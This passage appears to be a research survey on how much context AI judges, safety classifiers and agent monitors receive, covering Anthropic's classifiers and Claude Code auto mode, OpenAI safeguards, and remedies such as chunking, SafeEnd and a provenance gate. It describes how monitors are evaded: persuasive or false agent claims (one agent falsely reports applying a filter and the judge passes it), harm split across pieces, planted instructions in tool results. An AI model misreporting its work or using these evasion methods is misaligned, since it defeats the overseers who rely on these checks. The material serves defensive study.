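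Lù and colleagues also varied how GPT-4o mini saw the final page. Precision was 64.5% with a screenshot, 61.5% with a text description of the page's structure and 62.1% with both. They suggest that the extra information distracted the judge, but a difference of two points could easily be chance. The effect was much larger when the judge was asked whether the agent had kept repeating its actions. The judge caught 59.1% of such cases with neither version of the final page and 16.8% with both. The list of actions contains the evidence for that question, and the final page may have distracted the judge from it.

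An agent's reasoning can help a judge or mislead it. Adding the reasoning to three screenshots raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on phone records from 87.3% to 88.9% and made no difference to Qwen2.5-VL's. But in one website record, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the record. In the deletion case, the assistant's statement that the files are temporary could mislead a judge in the same way.

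A judge can avoid relying on that statement by inspecting the agent's environment. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), a set of 516 records from searches, data systems and graphical interfaces, judges that could do this consistently did better than judges that only read the record.

### Length and difficulty

Longer records tend to come from harder tasks. Agents in *WorldBench* (2026) succeeded less often on tasks that took them more actions. In *CodeTracer* (2026), harder programming tasks produced longer records, and finding the faulty steps took about twice as many tokens as it did for easy tasks.

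This can make length appear to affect accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of easy records and 65% of hard ones, regardless of length, and most of the long records are hard.

| | Easy records | Hard records | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 short records | 76 of 80 right | 13 of 20 right | 89% |
| 100 long records | 19 of 20 right | 52 of 80 right | 71% |

Accuracy drops by 18 points, but cutting a long record in half would not help this judge. The correlation in *TRAIL* could partly reflect differences other than length, since its software records were longer than its research records and came from a different agent doing different work.

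The bias can also have the opposite effect and make a judge look better on long records. If agents succeed on 70% of short tasks and 20% of long ones, a judge that always answers "failed" is right 30% of the time on short records and 80% on long ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 50% on both, which shows that it does no better than chance.

Longer records are also more likely to contain a wrong human label, because they have more steps to label. When reviewers rechecked some of *TRAIL*'s labels, they changed the labels on about 5% of the steps in both sets, so people weren't noticeably worse at labeling a step in the longer records. But if 5.5% of labels are wrong and the mistakes are independent, a record with 8 steps has a 36% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a record with 33 steps has an 85% chance. Madvil and colleagues found some mistakes that remained, including a record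 in which the annotators blamed the same malformed command on the tool in two steps and on the model in the next two.

Agreement between annotators also depends on which agent's records they are labeling. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two annotators agreed on 98.6% of one computer-use agent's records and 89.2% of another's. Labeling errors affect a judge's apparent accuracy. A judge that is right on 90% of yes-or-no verdicts, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', will appear to be right 88% of the time when 2% of the labels are wrong and 82% when 10% are.

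To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to change the length while keeping the case the same. *LongGuard* did this by adding filler around items with known labels. Ansari and colleagues cut real conversations short, which keeps the scenario the same but also removes some of what the judge has to assess. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rate on one agent's records may not apply to another's, and proposes a preregistered test of record length as the next step.

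Even a clean measurement of how length affects judges on these records would show little about manipulation. The agent that claimed to have applied the filter was probably mistaken, and most of the others were doing ordinary tasks with no reason to mislead a judge. A judge that scored 90% on the phone records could still be easily fooled by an agent trying to get its work approved. Such an agent could choose what to write in every step, and a longer record would give it more chances to do so.

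## What deployed safety classifiers are shown

Anthropic has made opposite choices about how much context to give two of its deployed AI judges, which it calls classifiers. It added context for the classifier that stops Claude from helping with weapons of mass destruction. It removed most of the context for the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code, then later added a few facts back. Both changes probably helped, but the published evidence doesn't establish how much.

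### Reading a reply together with its request

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older version used one judge to read the user's request and a smaller one to read Claude's reply without seeing the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attacks that exploited this separation. The replies looked harmless on their own because their meaning depended on the request.

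A better judge of replies would still lack the request, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced both judges with one "exchange classifier". It reads the request, then checks the reply in batches as Claude writes it.

Anthropic paid outside testers to try to break each design by getting detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions and each of those answers scored at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's.

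| | Separate judges | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Refusals in ordinary traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The rate of vulnerabilities fell by about half, but two events are very few. Suppose the two designs were equally vulnerable. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of all the queries, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The chance of seeing two or fewer is then

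$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}(0.245)^k(0.755)^{15-k}\approx 0.25.$$

Luck alone would produce a result at least this good about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the exchange classifier runs from about 0.1 to 3.2 vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries, a range that includes the old rate. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the queries as independent, and one skilled tester might send thousands of them.

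The designs also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate judges and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. But the exchange classifier was also larger than the model that had judged replies before. It was the size of Claude Haiku, and it increased the safeguards' compute use by half. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the classifier's size rather than from its access to the request.

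Two later designs also judged replies together with requests. Testers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against one and 1 in 198,000 against the other. Pooling all three request-aware designs gives 8 in 993,000, or 0.81 per 100,000. If they were no better than the old design, a result this good would occur about 4% of the time. But the later designs used newer models, and Anthropic had replaced four of the eight questions and changed what it paid testers. The pooled figures are better evidence that the whole system improved than that including the request caused the improvement. They also leave out attacks by experts outside the paid programme, some of which worked across questions against the first of the two later designs.

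The final system reduced the extra compute to roughly 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A check of Claude's internal activations, which takes very little compute, screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger judge.

### Removing what the assistant says

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user. Anthropic launched the mode on 24 March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). The classifier read the user's messages and the assistant's proposed actions. In the deletion case, it would have seen "Free up some space in this project" and the command that deletes `old_results`, but not the assistant's claim that the files were temporary or the folder listing.

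Anthropic removed the assistant's messages from the classifier's input because they could contain persuasive excuses, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action. Experiments on persuasion give some support to this worry. Anthropic also removed tool results, because text written by strangers enters the session through them. It argues that the classifier rarely needs them, since an action such as trying to send passwords to an unfamiliar website goes beyond the user's request whatever the assistant had just read.

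The classifier loses some useful information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the assistant proposes to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the assistant found the job number in a listing or made it up.

Removing text also works only if the remaining text is labelled with its real author. When Claude Code hands part of a task to a second assistant, the first assistant's instructions take the place of the user's messages in the second assistant's session, so anything they ask for would look as if the user had authorised it. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before the handover, while it's still clear that the user didn't write it.

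Anthropic compared three versions of the input on "overeager" actions, in which the assistant had gone beyond its authority while trying to help.

| What the classifier read | Result |
|---|---|
| User's messages and proposed actions | The version Anthropic chose |
| The same, plus the assistant's messages and tool results | Worse performance |
| Proposed actions alone | Fewest misses, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for |

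This is direct evidence from a company's own product that more text can make a judge worse. But Anthropic published no figures for the comparison, and the longer version added two kinds of text at once, so the cause could be persuasion, strangers' text or length. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the assistant less room to influence the verdict.

The chosen version missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

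Those rates depend heavily on how cautious the classifier is. Its first stage decides quickly and leans towards blocking, and its second reasons about whatever the first flagged before making a final decision. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Both stages read the same material apart from a final instruction, so a lower miss rate reported without the false-alarm rate is weak evidence about the effect of context.

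In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who asks the assistant to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Approval of one action also doesn't cover every similar action that follows. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change caused more problems than it solved. The classifier made these errors in interpreting the user's own words, so removing the assistant's arguments could not have prevented them.

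According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, a user who wants to clear a blocked action must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers only that action. The documentation also describes how missing context can cause errors in long sessions. The classifier looks in the conversation for limits such as "don't push" each time it checks an action, but a limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Users who need a firm guarantee have to set the limit as a permanent rule.

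### Facts the classifier could not see

At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or information about the environment was missing. In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such cases in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for tasks such as deleting old code branches or cancelling stale jobs. Many of the requests were vague, and there were always similar items nearby that the user had not authorised the assistant to touch.

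Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions. Some of these skipped the classifier by design, but the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 49%, no better than guessing. This roughly matches Xu's ceiling for a judge whose input barely distinguishes authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Ji and colleagues argue that checking authorisation properly would require the classifier to reason about the state of the environment, which this design avoids.

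They also caution against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17%, because they built cases at the edge of what the user had authorised. The false-alarm rate is probably somewhat inflated, since the assistant sometimes retried blocked commands one by one and each retry counted.

Anthropic later gave the classifier some of the missing facts. The August 2026 follow-up describes a two-week project in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work, and also added rules about handling data. Apollo then tried a set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it would previously have missed, and missed about 2% of those it would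 previously have caught. Across the seen and unseen attacks together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The results on unseen attacks are good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch particular examples. But Anthropic added the new facts and the new rules together, so we can't separate their effects. It also didn't report the false-alarm rate before and after the change, so the classifier may miss fewer attacks only because it became stricter.

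*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment with 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The researchers varied how much context a single AI judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, read. In some conditions, they first ran the command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the judge a short report of its effects.

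| What the judge read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins with the needed command blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report of effects, the full dialogue made the judge more cautious but not clearly better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. Adding the report greatly reduced both kinds of error. When the judge had the report, it did slightly worse if it also read the dialogue, with eight harmful outcomes instead of one. Wu and colleagues ran each task only once, so this difference could be due to chance, but the dialogue evidently added little.

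The improvement also depended on showing the judge the real effects. When the judge instead predicted them from the command and the files the command mentioned, harm fell to 3.9%, but the judge still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. A weaker judge benefited less from seeing the real effects. Its false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode inside Claude Code, with GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Anthropic's classifier model. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. Replacing the built-in check with their own system, which uses the report of effects, cut this to 6.9%. Because the classifier model was different, the result is better evidence of how much it matters what a judge can see than of how well Anthropic's product works. The tests also didn't include an attacker who knew about the isolated run and tried to behave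 well during it.

In the deletion case, a report of effects would list the removed measurement files before the deletion became permanent, going further than a check for unsaved work.

### Long coding sessions

Anthropic's August follow-up also compared auto mode with human reviewers. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

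The testers probably got used to approving requests, and they may have been less careful than usual because they were working in an artificial project with none of their own files at risk. Ordinary users aren't very strict either. They approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code.

The flat rate seems to conflict with the experiments in which filler made guardrails miss more harm. One possible explanation is that auto mode removes tool results, which would otherwise make up much of a long coding session, so the classifier's input contains less filler. Another is that the commands were dangerous enough for the classifier to block even with some loss of accuracy. Anthropic doesn't report the block rates at different lengths or the number of tokens the classifier read, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

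Auto mode also did better in records of real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

### Long conversations with ChatGPT

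According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

This statement is about ChatGPT's own safety training, not a separate judge. OpenAI said its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious content was, but it didn't attribute those errors to length. Judges are language models too, so the statement about ChatGPT is relevant to them, but it doesn't show that they weaken in the same way.

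OpenAI has since reported several changes, and in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. It chose conversations where failure was likely, which makes the result more impressive, but the test set is its own and outsiders can't check the scoring.

In May 2026 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT safety context from earlier conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. A request that looks ordinary in a new conversation may mean something else if the same person expressed an intention to hurt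 someone the day before.

In tests across several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In long single conversations, the improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The updates also included new training, so the summaries may account for only part of the improvement.

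A short summary can give a model an important fact without requiring it to search hundreds of messages, but any mistake in the summary also reaches the model. In OpenAI's evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

OpenAI's monitor for AI agents that work for hours or days now reads the whole course of an agent's work instead of single actions, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and trained them to do better.

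### Why opposite changes could both help

The two Anthropic systems guard against different threats. In one, the attacker is a user who wants help with a weapon. In the other, the assistant should follow the user's wishes, and the main risks are the assistant's mistakes and text from strangers. Both judges read the user's messages, so a rule of showing trusted text and hiding the rest can't explain the difference in what they are shown.

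| Material | Why the judge might need it | Who can influence it | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for help with a weapon | The reply's meaning may depend on it | The attacker | Added it |
| Coding user's messages | They show what the user authorised | The user | Kept them |
| Assistant's explanation | It may give a reason for the action | The assistant | Removed it |
| Tool results | They may show what the action affects | Sometimes strangers | Removed them |
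| State of the code repository | It shows what the action would expose or destroy | Mostly the user, with Claude Code's software doing the check | Added it |

An attacker's request for help with a weapon has to make Claude produce the harmful reply, so it must contain whatever gives that reply its meaning. The coding assistant's explanation of a deletion has no such constraint. This may be why adding the request helped while adding the explanation did harm, even though both are untrusted text. Neither company has tested this idea directly.

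Tool results are harder to classify because they mix useful facts with text that strangers can write. Anthropic removed them from the judge's input, then used its own software to check a few facts and supply them to the judge. The judge can learn that a repository is public without reading a web page or any of the repository's files, so strangers have less opportunity to write text that the judge reads.

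### What the company reports leave open

The automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, reads some of the text that auto mode removes. Anthropic paid a third party, Trajectory Labs, to test both products by attempting each of 72 attacks ten times. The attacks planted instructions in material the assistant would read.

| | Attacks that succeeded without the judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
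| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The test compares complete products, so it can't show which judge has the better input, even though the results appear to favour the one that reads less. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without any judge, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. OpenAI's reviewer faced many more attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and it stopped about two thirds of them. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

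Willison (2026) responded to the result for Claude by writing, "I'd like to see more independent confirmation of this." Most of the figures from both companies need independent confirmation too. Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's 52 real cases or OpenAI's long conversations, and the independent tests of auto mode used either unusually ambiguous requests or a different classifier model.

Replicating the published figures would not show how context affects the results, because the companies usually changed several things at once. A clearer test would keep the judge, its level of caution and the cases fixed, add or remove one kind of material at a time, and report both misses and false alarms. Anthropic came close when it compared the three versions of auto mode's input, but it has published only their ranking.

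## Tests of remedies

Researchers have tried to keep the benefit of context and reduce the harm by splitting the input, adding a corrective example, excluding outsiders' text, extracting the facts first, and training judges on long inputs. Most remedies help with the problem they were built for, but they cause false alarms, lose evidence or require more computing. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested eight defences for judges against 15 attacks, and none offered the best trade-off between robustness, usefulness and cost.

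### Splitting the input or sharpening attention

*LongGuard* found that filler hides a harmful passage by diluting it, so one remedy is to give the guardrail less text at a time. Chunked detection splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, has the guardrail judge each piece separately, and flags the whole input if any piece is judged unsafe.

Attention-head sharpening keeps the whole input and changes how the model computes attention. It selects up to 10% of the attention heads, those that most consistently gave harmful passages more attention than filler, and divides their scores by a number $\tau$ below 1 before the softmax step. With $\tau = 0.5$, every score doubles, which squares the ratio between any two weights. For example, a token with 10 times the weight of each of 1,000 others goes from 1% of a head's attention to 9%.

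In the full version of either method, the guardrail first reads the whole input as usual. If its verdict is "unsafe", that verdict is final. Otherwise, the system looks up the settings that worked best for inputs of that length and runs the guardrail again with them.

*LongGuard* reports average gains of 22% for chunking and 13% for sharpening across six guardrails and five tests. These are percentage points, because the average score rose from 61.8 to 83.6 with chunking (about 35% in relative terms) and to 74.3 with sharpening (about 20%). The average combines F1 on three tests with unsafe recall on the other two, which contain only attacks, so a guardrail that flagged everything would score 100 on them.

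The main test, which includes safe items, shows the cost:

| | F1 for harmful items | False alarms | Tokens processed at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 64.9 | 16.9% | 1× |
| Chunking | 82.0 | 29.4% | 2.9× |
| Sharpening | 76.4 | 21.9% | 1.8× |

The average gain also depends heavily on the guardrail. Chunking added about 40 points for two Nemotron guardrails and almost nothing for PolyGuard or the strict setting of Qwen3Guard, which had done fairly well without it. Some of the improvement has little to do with dilution. Chunking raised YuFeng-XGuard's recall on many-shot attacks from 10.6% to 100%, but without chunking, 88% of its outputs on that test weren't valid verdicts.

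Sharpening lowered false alarms on the other two tests with safe items, from 26.3% to 20.4% and from 24.9% to 15.8%. These drops are odd because the full method never overturns an "unsafe" verdict from the first reading. Perhaps some first readings produced no valid verdict, which *LongGuard* counts as an error, and the second reading produced one.

Chunking works with any guardrail, including one that a company offers only as a paid service. Sharpening requires access to the model's internals.

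### How false alarms add up

Suppose a guardrail wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent. For a harmless input cut into 32 pieces, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 27.5\%.$$

To bring the false-alarm rate down to 1%, the guardrail would have to flag only about 0.03% of harmless pieces, and a threshold that strict would probably let more harmful text through. Requiring two flagged pieces before raising an alarm would cut the rate to about 4%, but the guardrail would then miss any harmful passage that fits in one piece.

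In practice, errors tend to cluster. With pieces of 512 words and no other rules, the guardrails in *LongGuard* raised false alarms on 14.2% of safe inputs with one piece, 22.2% with eight and 34.9% with 64. If errors were independent, the rise from one piece to eight would imply about 64% with 64. Smaller pieces produced many more false alarms, with a rate of 75.5% when the longest inputs were cut into 512 pieces of 64 words. All these rates may be lower than an operator would see, because the researchers had removed in advance any filler that a guardrail flagged, which an operator can't do with real sessions.

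### Harm that no single piece contains

In the deletion case, the user might mention early in the session that `old_results` holds the only copy of a year's measurements. Three hours later, the assistant proposes to delete the folder. Neither passage is alarming by itself, so a judge that reads them separately has no reason to object.

*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) proves a limit on judges that see only one piece at a time. The limit amounts to the accuracy ceiling from Xu's *The Oversight Gap*, applied to each piece separately. If the total variation distance between harmful and harmless cases is 0.05 for a single piece, a judge that flags 5% of harmless pieces can catch at most 10% of harmful ones.

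Hu and Wang tested this by dividing a harmful program among messages from several AI agents. On one public benchmark, a trained detector ranked a harmful piece above a harmless one 82% to 84% of the time when the pieces still contained clues. When each piece looked ordinary, the detector did no better than chance, and joining the pieces into one text didn't help. A monitor that scored whether the pieces fitted together into a single object separated the harmful cases from the harmless ones perfectly.

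In complete runs with four open-weight models, between 58% and 100% of attacks got past monitors that read one piece at a time. In 50 attempts per model, none succeeded against a monitor that saw the reassembled program. But Hu and Wang had told that monitor how the pieces were disguised, which an operator normally wouldn't know.

*LongGuard* inserted each harmful passage in one piece, so its results can't measure what chunking misses when harm is scattered across the input. Reading the entire input first offers some protection, but only if the guardrail can recognise scattered harm in a long text.

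Another approach is to choose what the monitor assesses. Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 records. Monitors that assessed the agent's actions ranked harmful records above harmless ones 95% of the time for decomposition attacks and 99% for prompt injection. Monitors that assessed the content of the conversation did so only 52% of the time for prompt injection.

The monitors did much less well on timing. Pramod and colleagues also used a measure that credited a monitor only if its first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. An earlier flag interrupts work that is still harmless, and a later one is too late to prevent a data leak. All the monitors did poorly on decomposition attacks by this measure.

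### Adding a corrective example

Chen and colleagues explain many-shot attacks as a kind of temporary fine-tuning and use the same idea to defend against them. Their method, SafeEnd, appends one fixed example, a harmful request and a refusal, to every input. It needs no training or access to the model's internals.

They tested it with four kinds of attack on two sets of harmful requests. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, first for many-shot attacks with 32 examples on one set, then averaged over all eight combinations of attack and set.

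| Model | Many-shot, no defence | Many-shot, SafeEnd | All eight, no defence | All eight, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 76.7% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 45.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 46.6% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 40.0% | 2.1% |

SafeEnd had little effect on ordinary use. On seven benchmarks of general ability and long-text reading, no model lost more than 0.7 points. Refusals of harmless requests rose by less than half a point in three of four tests. In the fourth, Qwen's rate rose from 1.6% to 3.2%. The extra example added about 0.05 seconds to a reply.

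The example has to come at the end of the input. When Chen and colleagues put it at the start, many-shot attacks still succeeded on Llama 58.0% of the time. This result is hard to reconcile with their theory, in which the examples' effects are additive, so their order shouldn't matter much. A reminder just before the model answers might work for some simpler reason.

I would be cautious about the size of the gains.

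The success rates of two of the attacks fell to exactly 0% on all four models and both sets of requests, an unusually clean result. All four attacks predate the defence, so nobody had designed them to get around it.

Chen and colleagues measured whether chat models refuse, not whether judges reach the right verdict. The equivalent remedy for a judge would be a final example of a harmful item with the verdict "block". That might counteract a run of wrong approvals, but it might also make the judge block more harmless items. Temkit's results make the direction of the effect hard to predict, since one-sided histories didn't simply lead judges to copy the majority verdict. When the judge doesn't need the history, judging each item without it avoids the problem.

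### Deciding without the outsider's text

Labelling text by its source helps only if the judge gives the labels enough weight. Wang, Chi and Jiang tested this in *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026) on models that return only a probability, an option or a score. They had an AI system write comments that argued for a wrong decision without adding any facts about the case, and they labelled each comment as external. Because the facts and the question stayed the same, any change from a correct decision was an error.

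The labels alone were evidently not enough to prevent reversals. The comments reversed 75 of 216 correct decisions by Jev, a commercial model, and 47% to 67% of correct decisions by five other models. A separate check confirmed that the comments broke none of the rules in 65 of the 75 cases. Human reviewers examined 30 of the successful comments and did not agree on a new fact in any of them.

Wang and colleagues' defence, the Provenance Gate, separates text by source instead of trying to judge the comments. The application marks each source as authorised or unauthorised, and the model decides from the original record and the authorised text alone. The gate returns that decision. If the model decides differently when it also reads the unauthorised text, the gate holds back the change and reports it. The gate needs at most one extra query.

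In a further check, the model reports whether any authorised text changes the rule for deciding rather than the facts. If any does, a person reviews the case.

| Defence | Successful attacks on Jev that it blocked, of 75 |
|---|---|
| Repeating the task after the comments | 31 |
| Marking every space in the comments | 37 |
| Instructing the model to disregard the comments | 41 |
| Enclosing the comments in markers | 43 |
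| Sending low-confidence decisions to a person | 48 |
| Provenance Gate | 75 |

The first five figures overstate how well the defences work, because the attacker hadn't adapted to them. When Wang and colleagues ran the attack again with each of these defences in place, it succeeded only 24% to 38% less often than with no defence. Sending low-confidence decisions to a person meant reviewing 26% of the correct decisions that nobody had attacked.

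The gate's perfect score follows from its design, since text that never reaches the deciding query can't change the decision. But like the court that ignores all reports to protect itself from doctored ones, the gate also shuts out accurate information. If an outsider points out a mistake, the decision stays wrong until an authorised reviewer takes up the point. Anthropic made a similar trade-off in auto mode by removing the assistant's explanations.

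The gate accepted most legitimate updates. In 18 test records, each with one authorised change of fact, it accepted every change with Jev. With the smallest model, it held or escalated 45.5% of them, because that model often misclassified new facts as new rules.

The gate works only if the labels are correct. It can't detect a stranger's words that entered the record unlabelled, or a trusted source that someone has taken over. In the deletion case, software could confirm that the list of file names and sizes in `old_results` was accurate, but not that what a stranger wrote in one of the files, or even the name the stranger gave it, could be trusted. The application would have to separate the confirmed facts from the stranger's words before the judge read anything.

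### Extracting the facts first

One model could read the whole record and write down the relevant facts, and a second could reach a verdict from those notes. The second model would then read much less and see little of the persuasive text directly.

*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) tested a version of this on 1,500 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each judged every pair in four ways, with the answers in both orders, making 24,000 judgments in total. The table shows how often the models agreed with people.

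| Procedure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Read both answers and choose | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| List evidence and choose in the same step | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| List evidence, then choose from the list alone | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Assess each answer separately, then choose from the assessments alone | 67.3% | 69.2% |

Asking for evidence did no harm as long as the judge could still see the answers, but taking the answers away lowered performance by 4 to 6 points. Judges working from the list alone also changed their choice more often when the answers were swapped. Claude did so in 18.9% of pairs, up from 10.9% with ordinary judging, and GPT-5 in 15.9%, up from 8.3%. For Claude, the procedure used more than three times as many tokens.

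The notes may have left out distinctions that mattered, and the second step could not recover them. But the answers were short, with a median of about 1,000 to 3,100 characters per pair depending on the dataset, and contained nothing planted to mislead. Singh therefore measured the harm from extraction in a setting where it could do little good. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Arike and colleagues, which found that monitors often did better when shown less and proposed having one model quote the record and another score the quotes. Extraction may well do more good than harm on very long records, even though it doesn't on short ones.

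Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested a milder remedy in which judges list the evidence for and against a claim, then decide with both the list and the original evidence available. The judges had to classify claims as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. Without this step, four recent judges wrongly took a side on 21% to 48% of 150 claims whose evidence conflicted. The remedy roughly halved these errors, but the judges partly exchanged them for another mistake, calling one-sided evidence "conflicting".

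In most of the remaining errors, the judge had found the opposing evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra had listed it in 18 of the 27 cases where it still took a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of 33. A cheaper remedy was to explain in detail when to answer "conflicting". Compared with bare labels, this prevented between 23 and 57 errors per judge, and false "conflicting" verdicts became slightly rarer.

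### Training judges on long inputs

Developers have trained most judges on short text, which may explain some of the trouble judges have with long inputs. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained four judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters to handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

The main difficulty was getting reliable verdicts to train on, because even strong models misjudge very long inputs. The researchers first picked out the relevant passages and had a strong model judge the answers from those alone. They then put the discarded text back, so that the long input was paired with a verdict based on the short one. A second training stage rewarded explanations that agreed with the verdict.

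| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2 7B | 27.5 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.3 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.0 | 40.5 |
| Selene Mini 8B | 32.8 | 37.8 |

These gains of 5 to 16 points are less impressive because all four judges started below 37.5, which Tang and colleagues give as the score for random guessing. They started that low partly because long inputs made them give answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning to give a usable verdict. The best judge after training scored about 6 points above chance and 3 above Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores include tasks that involve ranking up to four answers. On choices between two answers, where guessing gives 50%, Qwen3 8B's average over seven kinds of task rose from about 42% to 61%.

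The training took less than 36 hours on eight graphics processors. Simply extending a judge's context window worked less well, because it improved results on long inputs but made the judge clearly worse on short ones. GPT-5.6's scores in Subramanian's tests suggest that newer general-purpose judges may need less help.

Guardrail developers have also started to address long inputs. *AprielGuard* (2025) includes an evaluation on conversations, incident reports and other material of up to 32,000 tokens. *Defensive M2S* (2026) trains three guardrails on conversations compressed to about 5% of their original length. This greatly reduces computation, but a guardrail can't detect a warning sign that the compression removed.

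### A test for a grader or monitor

A team can find out how its own judge will behave by running the same labelled items through it several times and changing one thing each time. The team cannot infer this from any of these results.

The items should come from the judge's real work, with people or a reliable check supplying the labels. A monitor needs harmful and harmless actions, and a grader needs wrong and right answers. The team then prepares these versions of every item:

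- the input as the judge normally sees it, run twice to measure how often verdicts change by chance
- the same input with harmless filler, up to the length of the longest real sessions
- the same input with a relevant fact from a trusted source, such as a folder listing or a reference answer
- the same input with a short argument for approval, of the kind an interested party might write
- the same input with a neutral paragraph as long as that argument
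- the same input with both the trusted fact and the argument

The numbers below are invented. They describe a monitor tested on 200 harmful and 200 harmless actions. The last two columns compare each verdict with the one from the first run.

| Version | Misses, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 | Right verdicts that became wrong | Wrong verdicts that became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal input | 40 | 20 | | |
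| Normal input, second run | 41 | 19 | 4 | 4 |
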